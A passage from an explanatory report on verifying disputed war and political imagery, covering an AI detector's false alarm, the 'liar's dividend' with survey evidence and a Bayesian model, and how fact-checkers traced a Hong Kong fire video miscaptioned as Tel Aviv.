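AI or Not later changed its verdict to "inconclusive". The company said that compression and the blurring of identifying details had affected the result, and that it had improved the detector. In May 2026, its chief executive still explained false alarms to NewsGuard by saying that low image quality could sometimes affect the response.

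The checks make it very likely that the picture was a photograph, but they don't establish who had died or how. Farid said he couldn't tell what it showed and that this was a question for a coroner. At the time, people were also repeating a claim that Hamas had beheaded 40 babies. No public evidence for that claim had appeared when 404 Media wrote its article, and a genuine photograph of a burned body doesn't support it.

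In this case, the fact-checkers had to correct a detector's mistake. Volunteers made a similar one. Poynter (2023) reported that a Community Note on X wrongly called a graphic image from the war AI-generated before the note disappeared.

### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron use the term *liar's dividend* for what people gain by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. The excuse is plausible because people know that convincing fakes exist. During the same war, some people claimed that a news conference by the director of a bombed Gaza hospital was AI-generated, although several sources had filmed it from different positions.

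*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), a paper on international criminal trials, gives the example of a commander who faces a video of himself giving an unlawful order and claims that somebody cloned his voice. Even if the judges don't believe him, the claim can help him by delaying the trial, forcing both sides to pay for experts and reducing the weight of the video as evidence.

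*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as a probability. Take a recording that has no signed record and that a detector hasn't flagged. The dividend is the chance that it is nevertheless fake, because that is how much doubt a reasonable viewer should have. If π is the share of fakes among unsigned recordings, *s* the detector's recall and *f* its false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives

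dividend = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

Suppose 100 of 1,000 unsigned recordings are fake, and the detector has a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. It misses 40 fakes and passes 882 genuine recordings, so the dividend is 40/922, or about 4%. If viewers believe half of all recordings are fake, the same calculation gives 29%. A politician can therefore gain when public fear of deepfakes is exaggerated, even if the number of deepfakes stays the same.

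Signing genuine recordings removes doubt about them but increases doubt about unsigned ones. If 80% of the 900 genuine recordings in the first example were signed, only 180 would remain unsigned. The detector would pass about 176 of those along with the same 40 fakes, and the dividend would rise to about 18%. This would be hard on a witness whose old phone can't sign a video. The model also assumes that nobody can forge a signed record, which is too optimistic after what happened with Nikon's camera.

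Real voters may not reason like this, so experiments are a better guide to what a denial achieves. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians. Falsely claiming that a story was misinformation won politicians more support than apologising or saying nothing, including among voters of different parties.

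*Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (2024), the researchers' own summary, reports that a false denial reduced opposition to the politician by 10 to 12 percentage points when the scandal appeared in a text report, but had no significant effect when it appeared on video.

A newer experiment by Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) found a benefit for video as well. Participants saw a video of a politician in one of two potentially scandalous incidents. The politician then either falsely called the video a deepfake or apologised. Participants who saw the denial rated the politician's leadership ability higher.

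The two results don't necessarily conflict. Grohmann and colleagues compared denial only with an apology, which admits the offence, so some of the difference may come from the harm done by apologising. They measured leadership ability, and a voter can think someone is a strong leader without supporting them. People may also have become more willing to believe that a video is fake since Schiff and colleagues collected their data, which was before realistic AI video was widely available. Repeating Schiff and colleagues' experiments now would test this.

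A screenshot of a detector's wrong verdict, like the one from AI or Not, looks like proof, so it could plausibly make a denial more effective. Neither study measured how much more effective.

### A Hong Kong fire presented as Tel Aviv

During the war that followed the US and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, many people posted old footage. On 17 March, an X user posted a 42-second video of fire engines and burning buildings. The Chinese caption said that Iranian missiles had hit Tel Aviv and that the city centre was "engulfed in a sea of flames". The claim was plausible because Iran was firing missiles at Israel. A strike near Tel Aviv killed two people the next day.

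AFP's *Footage of deadly Hong Kong building fire falsely linked to strikes* (2026) describes how the news agency used a reverse image search on Google to find the same clip on the Instagram account of Inmedia, a Hong Kong news outlet. Inmedia had posted it on 26 November 2025, with a caption about a fire that had broken out earlier that day. That was 94 days before the war began, so the video couldn't show an Iranian strike in that war.

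AFP then confirmed the location by matching the buildings and road signs in the video to Google Street View images of Hong Kong's Tai Po district from March 2024. Inmedia had also published clips of the fire from other angles. The fire was well documented. It killed 168 people and burned seven of the eight towers in a housing complex.

The earlier copy was the decisive evidence. Street View couldn't date the fire, since its images were 20 months older, but it confirmed that the Instagram post, unlike the later one, gave the right place. The software saved a great deal of time, because a person browsing Instagram would have struggled to find one clip among all its videos of fires. An AI detector would not have helped, because the footage was genuine.

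People kept reusing footage of the fire after the caption was disproved, presenting it as evidence of strikes by both sides. Tereszcuk (2026), in *Video Of Burning Tower Buildings Is NOT From Iranian Strikes*, found it in another post about Tel Aviv on 1 April. The Indian site The Quint found a version with more than 309,000 views that supposedly showed the Revolutionary Guards' headquarters in Tehran after an American attack.

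People also used old and AI-generated footage to support a single claim. Alphonso (2026), writing for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, examined three videos said to show Iranian strikes on sites of Mossad, Israel's intelligence agency. Two were probably AI-generated and the third came from Hong Kong. Someone who used a detector to identify the first two as AI-generated might have taken the third as confirmation of the story. By mid-March, Full Fact (*AI images, old videos and false viral claims*, 2026) had counted at least 15 miscaptioned videos and eight AI-generated images about the conflict, though it called this "just the tip of the iceberg".

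### What the six cases have in common

All six cases involved real events: an arrest, an earthquake, a senator's illness, a press call, a massacre and a war. Confirming the event in the news therefore couldn't show whether the picture was genuine. It may even have made people less careful, because the pictures fitted what they already knew.

The best evidence usually came from outside the disputed file. In the Minnesota, Edinburgh and Hong Kong cases, it was another copy or another photograph of the same scene. The Afghan pictures and the McConnell hospital picture had no such comparison, so verification relied mainly on a watermark. None of the six verifications depended on a percentage from an ordinary detector, although several detectors helped to correct AI or Not's mistake.

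The fact-checkers did not establish which program had added Levy Armstrong's tears, who had first posted the Afghan pictures or how the person in the Israeli photograph had died. They could still reject the false claims, because doing so required only part of each picture's history.

Six cases can't show how often these methods succeed, and neither could a much larger collection of published checks, because fact-checkers mostly publish the cases they can solve. Suppose a newsroom examines 100 suspicious pictures. It finds a watermark in 20 and publishes a check of each. It solves 20 of the other 80, publishes those checks too, and drops the remaining 60 pictures. Half of its published checks would then rely on a watermark, although only a fifth of the pictures had one.

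Snopes says in a newsletter that SynthID appears in practically all its articles about fake images because the tool is convenient, although it advises against using SynthID as the only source. The frequency of watermarks in those articles is therefore weak evidence of how many of the fakes in circulation have one.

Unsolved cases occasionally appear in news reports. In October 2023, the Israeli military released a recording that it described as a wiretapped conversation between two members of Hamas, and some listeners said it was fake. The *New York Times*, the BBC and CNN reported that they hadn't been able to verify it.
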